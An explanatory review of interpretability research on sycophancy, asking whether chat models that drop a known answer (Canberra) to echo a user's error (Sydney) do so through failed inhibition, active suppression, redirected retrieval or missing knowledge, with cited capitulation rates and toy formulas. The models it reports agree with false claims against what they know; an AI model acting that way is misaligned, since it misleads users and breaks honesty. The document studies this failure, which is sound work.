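# Why language models agree with users against their own knowledge: failed inhibition or active suppression

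## Sycophantic agreement and the tools for looking inside a model

Sycophancy, in research on large language models, is a tendency to go along with the user at the expense of sound judgement. Its most studied form concerns plain facts. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia may well answer "Sydney" if the user adds "I think it's Sydney". Only the prompt differs between the two cases; the model's weights, the numbers that hold whatever it learned in training, are the same.

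Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers tune chat models on human judgements of which responses are better, and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Early tests by Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grows with model size and with this kind of tuning, as Tran recounts in *Not One Belief* (2026). Sharma and colleagues then traced it partly to raters who reward agreement. But this doesn't explain what happens inside the model when it answers Sydney instead of Canberra. Researchers have proposed that a signal marking the user's error is too weak to prevent agreement, that pressure suppresses the correct answer, or that the user's opinion misdirects the model's search for an answer. Choosing between these proposals requires a precise definition of sycophancy and some knowledge of how researchers examine a model's internals.

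### What counts as sycophantic agreement

*Sycophantic agreement* means abandoning an answer the model gets right unprompted and giving one that agrees with or placates the user instead. This definition makes no claim about the model's motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also treats sycophancy as a pattern in outputs, since intent cannot be observed in most experiments.

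The term "sycophancy" is broader. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that studied open capitulation to a user's factual error; others used the word for flattery, validating feelings, or silently accepting a flawed premise. Of the 106 experts they also surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. This loose usage affects benchmark rankings. SycEval, which tests resistance to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranks it as the least.

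*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it rates that position or the person holding it. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model can praise the user while disagreeing ("You obviously know your geography, but the capital is Canberra") or agree without praising them ("Sydney").

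If a model answers Sydney when nobody has suggested it, the error isn't sycophancy. To exclude such cases, experimenters first ask the question in a *plain run*, with no opinion attached, and keep only the items the model gets right. In the *pressured run*, they ask the same question with an opinion, a doubt or other social pressure added. Some filter more strictly than others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as known only if its log-probability exceeds that of its nearest rival by at least 1.0, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable, and the model produces it in at least 80% of 50 random samples. Requiring only one correct reply would let in lucky guesses, which a model can drop under pressure without contradicting anything it knows.

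Justified updating is harder to distinguish from sycophancy, because in both cases the user says something and the answer changes. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions, all of them necessary. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a leading question or pushback on the last reply. The response shifts towards that cue. The shift weakens factual grounding, scrutiny, consistency or correction. A change of answer based on new evidence doesn't meet the third condition, so it doesn't count as sycophancy.

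Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that a revised answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be right. For example, it is reasonable for a model to revise its answer when a user pastes in an official-looking notice that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney, even if the notice proves to be a forgery, but not when the user only says "I think it's Sydney".

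Their experiments suggest that the two cases differ in degree more than in kind. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) answered correctly, added a claim endorsing a wrong option, and varied who made it. The models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user's own belief, and they followed a source more often as its stated track record improved. Telling a model that only a private grader, and not the user, would see its answer made little difference, although the researchers had checked that the models understood the instruction. If the models were seeking the user's approval, the false claim should have swayed them less in this condition. The common explanation that a model knows the right answer but flatters the user is therefore at best incomplete. The test is not decisive, because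 training that rewarded agreement could have instilled a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

The same study shows that a low score can mislead, because some apparent resistance to sycophancy is a general reluctance to change answers. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. But on half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the user suggested the right answer, so these rates include yielding to correct suggestions. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still changed its answer in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

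### A stated opinion and a bare doubt

If a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney", the text contains a rival answer that the model can copy. Another user might wait for the model to answer Canberra and then ask "Are you sure?" This kind of doubt, called *content-free pushback*, names no alternative, so if the model changes its answer, the replacement has to come from its own stored knowledge. Li and colleagues also count giving way to content-free pushback as sycophancy, in a category they call stance instability.

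Tran separated the user's stance from the answer the user names, using 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model got 119 right at first (the reported accuracies imply this figure). Asking it to answer again turned 5 of those wrong. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative turned 71 wrong, and simply stating a plausible wrong answer turned 77 wrong. A message that did both turned 30 wrong, fewer than either did alone. The challenge with no alternative also corrected 12 wrong answers, and Tran interprets its effect as something like added randomness, which dislodges an answer without favoring a particular replacement. Naming an answer pushes the model toward it, whether it is right or wrong. When the user simply stated the correct answer, 57 wrong answers became right.

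These counts come from one small model in a mostly exploratory study, and other work finds a different ordering. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and explicit false counter-claims changed 15–34%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that every model tested agreed more when the challenge named a wrong answer than when it named none. Wording may explain part of the discrepancy, since "I think that's wrong" is a claim of error and "Are you sure?" is only a question. Models also differ widely. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), "Are you sure?" raised one model's correct answers from 169 to 174 and cut another's from 133 to 67.

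In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that one set of components responds to a stated opinion and a distinct set responds to content-free pushback. Averaging over both forms of pressure could therefore hide two different processes.

### From prompt to answer

Chat models are transformers: networks that pass text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers. Take the plain run, and suppose that the prompt ends just where the answer should begin, with "The capital of Australia is". At every token the model keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which each layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the *residual stream*. With *h* for the vector as it enters a layer, the layer computes

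*h′* = *h* + Attn(LN(*h*))

*h*(next) = *h′* + MLP(LN(*h′*))

where LN rescales the vector, Attn is the attention step and MLP is a small feed-forward network.

Each layer has multiple *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier token positions into the current one. At the final token, "is", a head can bring over what the model has assembled at "capital" and "Australia". In the pressured run, a head can also bring over information from "Sydney". An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. Interpretability researchers commonly credit MLP layers with much of the recall of stored facts, which here means getting from "Australia" and "capital" to something that points towards Canberra.

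After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a *logit*, the raw score of a possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. In an invented example, Canberra scores 14 and Sydney 11, so Canberra is about 20 times (e³) as probable as Sydney. If the user's remark lowers Canberra to 12 and raises Sydney to 13, Sydney becomes about 2.7 times as probable as Canberra.

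Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final gap is, apart from the rescaling, a sum of contributions, some favouring Canberra and some favouring Sydney. In the invented example, Canberra lost two points and Sydney gained two. The answer would also have flipped if Sydney alone had gained four points, or if Canberra alone had lost four. Because the model's answer is the same in all three cases, researchers look at the vectors to tell them apart.

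### What each tool can show

Researchers who have a model's weights can record and overwrite any of its internal states. Recording shows that information is present, but only overwriting can show that the model uses it. As Shapira and colleagues note, a representation can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's recorded states. They might collect the residual stream from thousands of pressured runs, label each by whether the user was right, and test whether the classifier can sort new cases. If it can, the states contain that information in a form a simple rule can extract, though the model itself may not use it. A probe can also detect a property related to the intended one. Tran trained a probe to tell correct first answers from incorrect ones, and on Qwen2.5-7B its score later rose both when the model switched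 to the truth and when it stuck to an error. A truth detector's score should not rise when the model sticks to an error.

The *logit lens* needs no training. It scores the vector at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last, so one can track the scores for Canberra and Sydney from layer to layer. It too shows only that information is present, and it detects only information that already has the form of an answer. It would miss a stored reference to "whatever the user prefers". Chen and colleagues ran into this limitation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, where the user's opinion was already affecting the final answer several layers before the lens showed any candidate answer leading.

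A *sparse autoencoder* learns a very large dictionary of features and rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that single features match ideas a person can name. One feature might respond to Australian cities and another to a user voicing a mistaken belief. People name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation. As with a probe, an active feature is evidence that the information is present in the state. Showing that the model uses the feature requires deleting or boosting it and seeing the answer change.

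*Activation patching* directly tests whether the model uses the information in an internal state. The researcher runs the plain prompt, stores the state at a chosen layer and position, then runs the pressured prompt with the stored state swapped in. If the answer changes from Sydney back to Canberra, something in the swapped state caused the change. Repeating the swap for each layer and each head shows where the user's remark takes effect. Because the whole state is swapped at once, a successful swap doesn't show which part of it changed the answer. Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding a comparison run that contained no opinion but swapped the letters attached to two answer options, so that the right letter changed for a reason unrelated to any opinion. A head that matters only in the opinion run is probably handling the opinion, while a head that matters in both runs is probably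 retrieving answers in general.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. If removing one head brings back the answer "Canberra" in the pressured run and leaves plain answers intact, the model was using that head for something fairly specific. The check on plain answers is essential because a badly damaged network will stop agreeing with anyone. If ablation changes nothing, the evidence is weaker, because other components may make up for the missing one.

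*Steering* adds a direction to the model's internal states, or subtracts it, while the model runs. If adding the direction makes the model agree more, the direction can cause agreement. This causal evidence is limited, because an unnaturally large change may produce agreement through a mechanism that ordinary prompts don't use.

### Agreement, praise and genuine agreement as separate directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues used several of these tools to test whether sycophancy is a single thing inside a model. They built templated exchanges from simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in, and independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. They counted echoing a false claim as sycophantic agreement and echoing a true one as genuine agreement. For each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream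 over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. The resulting direction can serve as both a probe and a steering vector.

The study measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example of the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen non-example, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement only moderately in layers 5 to 15 (about 0.6 to 0.8) and almost perfectly in layers 20 to 30 (above 0.97). Praise was separable by layer 8. The angles between the directions fit these results. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Between sycophantic and genuine agreement, it fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30 on. Between praise and either kind of agreement,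 it stayed below 0.2. The model seems to represent first that a response agrees with the user, and only later whether what it agrees with is true. Four other models, of 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers then steered three of the models. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7.1 and 0.55. The praise direction in that model had a larger but less specific effect, changing praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The effect of the agreement direction was smaller on harder questions about popular misconceptions, which were not filtered for what the model knew. Subtracting the direction there lowered Qwen3-30B's rate of agreeing with misinformation from 49.8%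 to 45.3%.

The experiment supports a narrower claim about Canberra and Sydney than its numbers might suggest. Vennemeyer and colleagues read the model's states at the end of the response, after the answer was written. A difference at that point could reflect the false sentence the model had just written rather than the step that determined the answer "Sydney". After their strict filtering, the model also almost never agreed with false claims unless they steered it. They showed that the direction can cause sycophantic agreement, but not that a user's remark works through it.

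Still, a single overactive "agree" switch would not produce this pattern. Both responses echo the user, but the internal states differ according to whether the user is right. By the end of a reply that says Sydney, the model carries information that distinguishes this case from one in which the user correctly said Canberra. What happened to the correct answer along the way is still unknown. The user would see the same reply whether the model computed Canberra but scored Sydney higher, computed Canberra and then lowered its score, or never retrieved Canberra.

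## The rival accounts stated exactly

The *accuracy pathway* is the set of components that raise Canberra's score in the plain run. Three of the rival accounts differ over what happens to this pathway once the user adds "I think it's Sydney". In the fourth, nothing in the model ever marks the user's claim as wrong. The four labels used here group claims that researchers have made in different words.

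### Four accounts and what would refute each

On the *inhibitory failure* account, the accuracy pathway still works under pressure, but the signal that should hold back agreement is absent or too weak. This account makes two testable claims. First, the pathway adds about as much to Canberra's logit in the pressured run as in the plain run. Second, the model has a component that inhibits agreement, and removing it makes the model give in on questions where it would otherwise have resisted. Without evidence of such a component, saying that inhibition failed only restates the fact that the model agreed.

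Suppose some component registers an error when the model judges the bare statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A *silent detector* does not respond when a user offers the same claim as an opinion. An *outweighed detector* does respond but has too little influence on the answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) calls this "registered-but-overridden". We can distinguish the two by recording the component in runs where the model answers "Sydney". The error signal should be missing if the detector is silent and present if it is outweighed.

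According to the *active suppression* account, pressure recruits components that reduce the accuracy pathway's output. These components must therefore lower Canberra's score more in the pressured run than in a comparable run without pressure. Removing them from the pressured run should also restore some of that score. If no removal restores any of it, that counts against the account.

Suppression could work at either end of the pathway. A component might write a vector at the final position that points away from Canberra's stored direction, cancelling part of the pathway's contribution after it has been delivered in full. Alternatively, pressure might damp the features that feed the pathway, such as those for "Australia" or "capital city", so that the pathway adds less to Canberra's score. With the logit lens, a direct write would typically appear as a rise in Canberra's score followed by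 a fall, while damping would appear as a rise that stays small.

In *redirected retrieval*, the user's opinion steers the components that usually fetch the answer, so they fetch the user's answer and never the correct one. Chen and colleagues divide the process into two steps. The model first writes the user's opinion into the vector at the final position, in a form that the logit lens cannot decode ("opinion registration"). It later writes a candidate answer there in a form that the lens can decode ("answer retrieval"). Redirected retrieval means that registration changes what retrieval fetches. The account would be false if Canberra reached the final position as strongly as in the plain run before Sydney overtook it, or if Sydney arrived through components that play no part in ordinary retrieval. Finding Canberra with a probe at an earlier position, such as the word "Australia", would not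 refute the account, because the model may hold the right answer there and never move it to the final position.

*Absent knowledge* is the account that the model has no internal signal distinguishing the user's error from the truth. In the simplest case, the model doesn't know the capital of Australia. Experimenters exclude this by screening questions in a plain run, but some screens are stricter than others. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, kept a science question if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten neutral runs. A model guessing blindly and independently among four options would pass about 2% of the time. If it could rule out two options and guessed between the others, it would pass about 38% of the time. A model that consistently favoured one letter would also pass whenever that letter was correct. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by swapping the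 letters, and then the texts, of the correct option and each of the three wrong ones, and kept a question only if the model followed the correct text through all six swaps.

Even a strict screen does not rule out a subtler form of absent knowledge. A model can store the fact that Canberra is the capital but never compare it with what the user said, and without that comparison it has no signal that the user is wrong. This resembles a silent detector, except that a silent detector works in some other setting. If the model lacks the signal altogether, the signal should be missing even when someone asks directly whether Sydney is the capital. A reliable error signal in any setting therefore refutes absent knowledge for that model and that kind of question.

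More than one account can be true of the same model. It may both inhibit agreement too weakly and actively suppress what it knows, or it may respond one way when a user states an opinion and another way when the user only expresses doubt. Redirected retrieval does not easily explain why a model gives in to "Are you sure?", because the question doesn't contain an answer for the retrieval components to fetch.

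### What inhibition means without inhibitory cells

Brains contain neurons whose main effect is to quieten other neurons, but transformers have no such class of unit. Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and one vector can raise some tokens' scores while lowering others. Whether a head inhibits anything therefore depends on what it adds in a given context.

A component can inhibit an answer directly, by writing a vector that lowers its logit. It can also inhibit another feature by giving it negative input, and if this pushes the feature below its threshold, everything that depends on the feature loses that input. Tokens also compete for attention, because each head divides a fixed total among earlier tokens, so giving more to "Sydney" leaves less for "Australia". If the head then outputs a weaker signal for Canberra, its output has been damped, which fits active suppression,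 whereas a signal for Sydney instead fits redirected retrieval.

A fall in Canberra's probability does not by itself establish inhibition. If only Sydney's logit rises, from 11 to 15, Canberra's probability can drop from about 95% to 27% while its own logit stays at 14. Showing suppression requires measuring Canberra's logit or the contributions that make it up.

Even the gap between two logits can mislead, because it doesn't show which logit a component changed. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, the model scored the false word above the true one in 96% of cases. This is not a rate of sycophancy, because the word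 "Redefine" invites the model to accept the falsehood. For each component, the researchers subtracted the logit it added to "Apple" from the logit it added to "Google". A result of −3 could mean that the component raised "Apple" by three points or lowered "Google" by three.

They found that the heads favouring the true answer worked by lowering the score of "Google". *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports the same for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model. In this report's terms, such heads belong to the brake rather than the accuracy pathway, even though both improve the true answer's margin.

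Broader uses of the word "inhibition" blur this distinction. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features into units modelled loosely on brain regions. They class sycophancy as a failure of behavioural control, in which content is "incorrectly inhibited, executed or socially modulated". They report that sycophantic responses differ from normal ones more in control-related units than in units that represent content. If their labels for the units are right, this counts against the view that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. It doesn't distinguish failed inhibition from active suppression, because both would be failures of control.

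### A toy model

A small formula shows how different causes can produce the same answer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has measured these quantities in a real model. Let *D* be Canberra's logit minus Sydney's:

*D* = *a*(1 − *s*) − *g*(1 − *k*)

Here *a* is the support that the accuracy pathway gives Canberra, and *g* is the pull of agreement towards Sydney. The suppression *s* is the fraction of *a* that pressure removes, and the brake *k* is the fraction of *g* that the model holds back. Both run from 0 to 1. The model answers Canberra when *D* is above zero and Sydney when it is below. In the plain run there is no pull and no suppression, so *D* equals *a*, which is 4 throughout this example.

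| Pressured run | *s* | *k* | *g* | Support left for Canberra | Pull left towards Sydney | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model resists | 0 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake fails | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Support suppressed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Pull is stronger | 0 | 0.6 | 11 | 4 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

Sydney becomes about 1.6 times as probable as Canberra when the brake fails, and about 1.5 times as probable when pressure suppresses Canberra's support. Canberra keeps all its support in the first case and loses 60% of it in the second, but nobody could tell from the replies which had happened. A successful remedy wouldn't identify the cause either. Strengthening the brake from 0.6 to 0.7 would make Canberra the more probable answer again in the suppressed case (*D* = 0.1), even though the brake hadn't failed.

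The two causes differ in how much pull they need to change the answer. If *g* is smaller than *a*, a failed brake cannot change the answer by itself. With *g* at 3, releasing the brake completely still leaves *D* at 1. Suppression can change the answer even with this weak pull. With the brake at 0.6, removing three quarters of Canberra's support brings *D* to −0.2. Inhibitory failure therefore requires the unchecked pull of agreement to outweigh what the model knows.

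*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that factual sycophancy is probably a failure of a more general behaviour, in which the model takes in information from the context but gives the user's position too much weight. This corresponds to the stronger-pull case, where *g* is too large and the brake need not have weakened. The formula cannot distinguish this case from a failed brake, because the answer depends only on the product *g*(1 − *k*). The distinction is meaningful only if researchers can find the brake as a separate component.

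Different variants of each account can also produce the same *D*. A brake of 0.1 could come from a detector that responds at a tenth of its usual strength, or from one that responds fully but has a tenth of the influence it needs. A suppression of 0.6 could mean that the pathway delivers 1.6 points, or that it delivers 4 and another component subtracts 2.4.

Absent knowledge restricts *k*. Without a signal that distinguishes a false claim from a true one, the brake cannot depend on whether the user is right, so it must hold back agreement with "Sydney" just as much as agreement with "Canberra". Such a model could still answer correctly whenever *a* was large enough.

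Redirected retrieval doesn't fit the formula, because it changes what the accuracy pathway produces. Let *r* be the fraction of the retrieval components' output that now goes to Sydney. Leaving out any separate pull of agreement, Canberra receives *a*(1 − *r*) and Sydney receives *ar*, so that

*D* = *a*(1 − 2*r*)

With *r* at 0.6, *D* is −0.8, and with full redirection it is −4. In the original formula, with *g* at zero, no permitted value of *s* can bring *D* below zero, because suppression can remove Canberra's support but cannot transfer it to Sydney. The formula can match −4 if *s* is set to 1, *g* to 4 and *k* to 0, but those values would describe a suppressor and a separate pull toward agreement. The model has neither, only its ordinary retrieval mechanism directed at the wrong city.

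### Precedents from other behaviours

Researchers had traced both active suppression and failed inhibition in language models before applying these ideas to sycophancy. The clearest case of suppression is L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) described in *Copy Suppression*. It counteracts naive repetition. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which can leave "war" ahead.

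The evidence comes from the head's weights as well as its behaviour. For about 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. On ordinary web text, the researchers also compared removing everything the head does except this mechanism with removing the head's direct effect altogether. The mechanism alone accounted for 76.9% of that effect.

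Earlier studies had found heads of this kind working against the correct answer. In one test, the model completes a sentence about Mary giving a bottle of milk to John, where the correct next word is "John". Some heads raise the score of "John" by copying it from earlier in the sentence, and L10H7 lowers it because it acts on copied words whether or not they are right. A transformer can therefore learn to lower the score of a correct answer as a side effect of something that improves its predictions overall. This doesn't show that social pressure activates such a head. GPT-2 small is a text predictor without chat training, and McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when copy suppression switches on or how strongly.

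Copy suppression is also one reason a network can partly compensate for an ablated component. If researchers remove the heads that copy "John", L10H7 has less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks and the answer changes less than they might expect. In the John and Mary test, L10H7 and one similar head accounted for 39% of this compensation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a brake on answering in a much more capable chat model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that the researchers call "can't answer" seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and it pushes the model towards an apology. Features for familiar people and topics inhibit that group, so the model answers "basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar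 name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The "can't answer" group normally stops the model from guessing, but it can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

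In the Karpathy example, the brake fails because it is actively inhibited. The two accounts therefore differ in what is inhibited, and the labels "active" and "passive" distinguish them poorly. A user's confident tone would cause inhibitory failure if it inhibited the features that hold back agreement, and active suppression if it inhibited the features that lead to the answer "Canberra".

The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features well beyond their ordinary levels to get clear effects, and boosting the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model refuse. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit also inhibits answering without knowledge, and agreement with a false claim may not be inhibited in a similar way.

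The same study contains an artificial case of redirected retrieval. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas and answers Austin. When the researchers turned those features down and turned on features for California, it answered Sacramento. The step from state to capital still worked, but it started from California. For redirected retrieval to explain agreement with users, a user's opinion would have to produce a comparable change through the prompt alone.

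### A head that fits two definitions

Copy suppression also shows that researchers cannot sort heads permanently into brakes and suppressors. L10H7 is one of the heads that favoured "Apple" over "Google" in the experiments by Ortu and colleagues. It may have done so by making words the model treats as false less likely, or by making any word the model is about to copy less likely. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations with prompts containing true statements, and found that the heads held back the correct word too. In these models, the apparent defence of facts was a general check on copying, though its strength varied with the subject matter.

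If a user asking about Australia's capital opens with "I think it's Sydney" and the model is about to repeat "Sydney", such a head makes that word less likely and so reduces agreement. If the model has already answered "Canberra" and is about to repeat it when the user asks "Are you sure?", the same head makes the correct answer less likely. This is an inference from how L10H7 works, since neither study tested conversations.

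Chen and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some heads favoured the correct answer when the user named a rival answer and worked against it when the user expressed only doubt. Copy suppression would explain the reversal, but these heads don't closely match L10H7, which sits near the end of its network and responds to a word the model is already predicting. The Llama heads act earlier, before the logit lens shows any answer in the lead, so they may be doing something else whose effect happens to change sign.

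The definitions can cover a head like this if they describe what it does in a particular run. When it lowers Sydney's score, it is part of the inhibition, and inhibitory failure would mean that it lowered the score too little. This inhibition doesn't require knowledge that the user is wrong, so it could exist even in a model with no error signal. When the head lowers Canberra's score, this counts as active suppression only if the user's pressure caused it. To test this, we can compare the head's effect after the user's objection with its effect after a neutral follow-up such as "Please repeat your answer", where Canberra is just as available to copy. If the head lowers Canberra's score by the same amount after both messages, the pressure did not cause the reduction, and the change of answer must have another cause.

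## Measurements that can tell the accounts apart

When a user says "I think it's Sydney", most measures of the model's preference for Canberra fall. Many of these measures fall whenever support for Sydney rises, so they would give the same reading whether the remark suppressed the correct answer or inhibition failed and left support for Canberra unchanged.

### Scores that fall without suppression

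Because probabilities sum to one, Canberra's probability can fall without any change in its logit, as in the earlier example. Probabilities can also hide real suppression. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle multiple-choice questions, notes that a component can push an option's logit below average with no visible effect after softmax, because suppressed and average options may both have probabilities close to zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

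Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, concluded that user opinions "actively suppress" what a model has learned. Part of their evidence is a measure they call the Decision Score. At each layer they used the logit lens to obtain a logit for each of four options, and then rescaled them:

DS(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − *l*min) / (*l*max − *l*min)

Here *l*ₓ is the logit of option *x*, and *l*min and *l*max are the lowest and highest of the four. The leading option therefore always scores 1 and the last always scores 0. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid division by zero.)

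Suppose B is correct and the user suggests A. The numbers below are invented.

| | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C | Logit D | DS(A) | DS(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain run | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pressure adds 8 to A | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Pressure lowers B | 2 | 1.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |

Adding 8 to A's logit and changing nothing else lowers B's score from 1 to 4/9, or about 0.44. Lowering B's logit from 5 to 1.44 and leaving A's unchanged produces the same two scores. Plotting C and D as well wouldn't help, because their scores are 0 in both cases. A falling Decision Score therefore cannot show suppression, although Wang and colleagues may be right that it occurs.

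Some probes have the same weakness. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, studied pressure from other models whose wrong answers appear in the prompt. They trained a four-way probe to read the correct option from runs without pressure, then applied it unchanged to runs with pressure. They took accuracy near chance (25%) as a sign that pressure had degraded the correct answer, and accuracy below chance as a sign that pressure had replaced it with the wrong one. But a four-way probe picks the option with the most evidence, so its accuracy could also fall below chance if evidence for the wrong answer grew while evidence for the right one stayed intact.

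Patching experiments usually rely on the *normalised logit difference*. Let Δ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. The effect of a patch is then

(Δpatched − Δpressured) / (Δplain − Δpressured)

which is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it restored the plain run's margin. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability, partly because it does detect components that work against the right answer. Like any gap between two logits, though, it doesn't show which of them a component moved.

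In the earlier example, the logits for Canberra and Sydney are 14 and 11 in the plain run, and 12 and 13 under pressure, so the difference falls from 3 to −1. Patching one head brings Canberra back to 14 and leaves Sydney at 13. Patching another brings Sydney back to 11 and leaves Canberra at 12. Either patch raises the difference to 1, which recovers half of the drop, so both heads score 0.5 even though the first had been suppressing the correct answer and the second had been promoting the wrong one. Researchers already compute both logits to get the difference, so they could report them separately.

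### Five tests and their predictions

The table lists the result each account predicts for five tests. These predictions follow from the accounts' definitions. "Agreement components" are the components that carry the user's opinion or the pull towards it.

| Test | Inhibitory failure | Active suppression | Redirected retrieval | Absent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track each logit against the unmentioned options | Canberra holds and Sydney rises | Canberra falls | Canberra stays near the unmentioned options and Sydney takes its place | Canberra holds and Sydney rises |
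| Ablate a component and note the sign | Removing the brake raises Sydney | Removing the suppressor raises Canberra | Removing the heads that carry the opinion raises Canberra and lowers Sydney | No removal raises agreement with false claims more than with true ones |
| Patch accuracy and agreement components separately and together | Only the agreement patch helps, and it restores the whole margin | The agreement patch restores only part of the margin | Either patch restores the whole margin | Same as inhibitory failure |
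| Push back without naming a rival answer | Little change, because no rival answer gains a pull | Canberra falls and the runner-up wins | Little change, because there is no rival answer to fetch | Right and wrong first answers change equally often |
| Compare yielded with resisted questions | The error signal, or its effect, is weaker where the model yields | The suppressor is stronger where the model yields | Retrieval heads carry Sydney where the model yields | No error signal differs, only the strength of support or pull |

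Each account shares some predictions with another. Inhibitory failure and absent knowledge differ only in whether the model has a signal that tracks the user's error, so following the logits cannot tell them apart. Each test can also give a false reading.

### Each answer's own logit

Only the gaps between logits matter, so a change in Canberra's logit needs a reference, such as the logits of options that nobody mentioned. Suppose the question about Australia's capital also offers Melbourne and Perth. The user's remark has singled out Canberra if it lowers only Canberra's logit by two points, but not if it lowers all four cities' logits by two points, which could happen because the model has become likelier to begin its reply with "Actually".

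If the failure is purely inhibitory, Canberra should keep its lead over Melbourne and Perth at every layer while Sydney overtakes it. If Canberra loses that lead, either active suppression or redirected retrieval could be responsible. A lead that rises and then falls would point to a direct write against Canberra, but one that never develops could result from damping or redirection. Under full redirection, Sydney should also rise about as high as Canberra did in the plain run, because the same components now retrieve it. Damping doesn't require this, but a separate boost to Sydney could produce the same result, so this test is better at ruling out a pure failure of inhibition than at distinguishing suppression from redirection.

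Chen and colleagues came close to this test by plotting the unmentioned options separately. But they plotted each option's share of the four options' total probability, so a rise in the probability of the user's answer would still lower every other curve.

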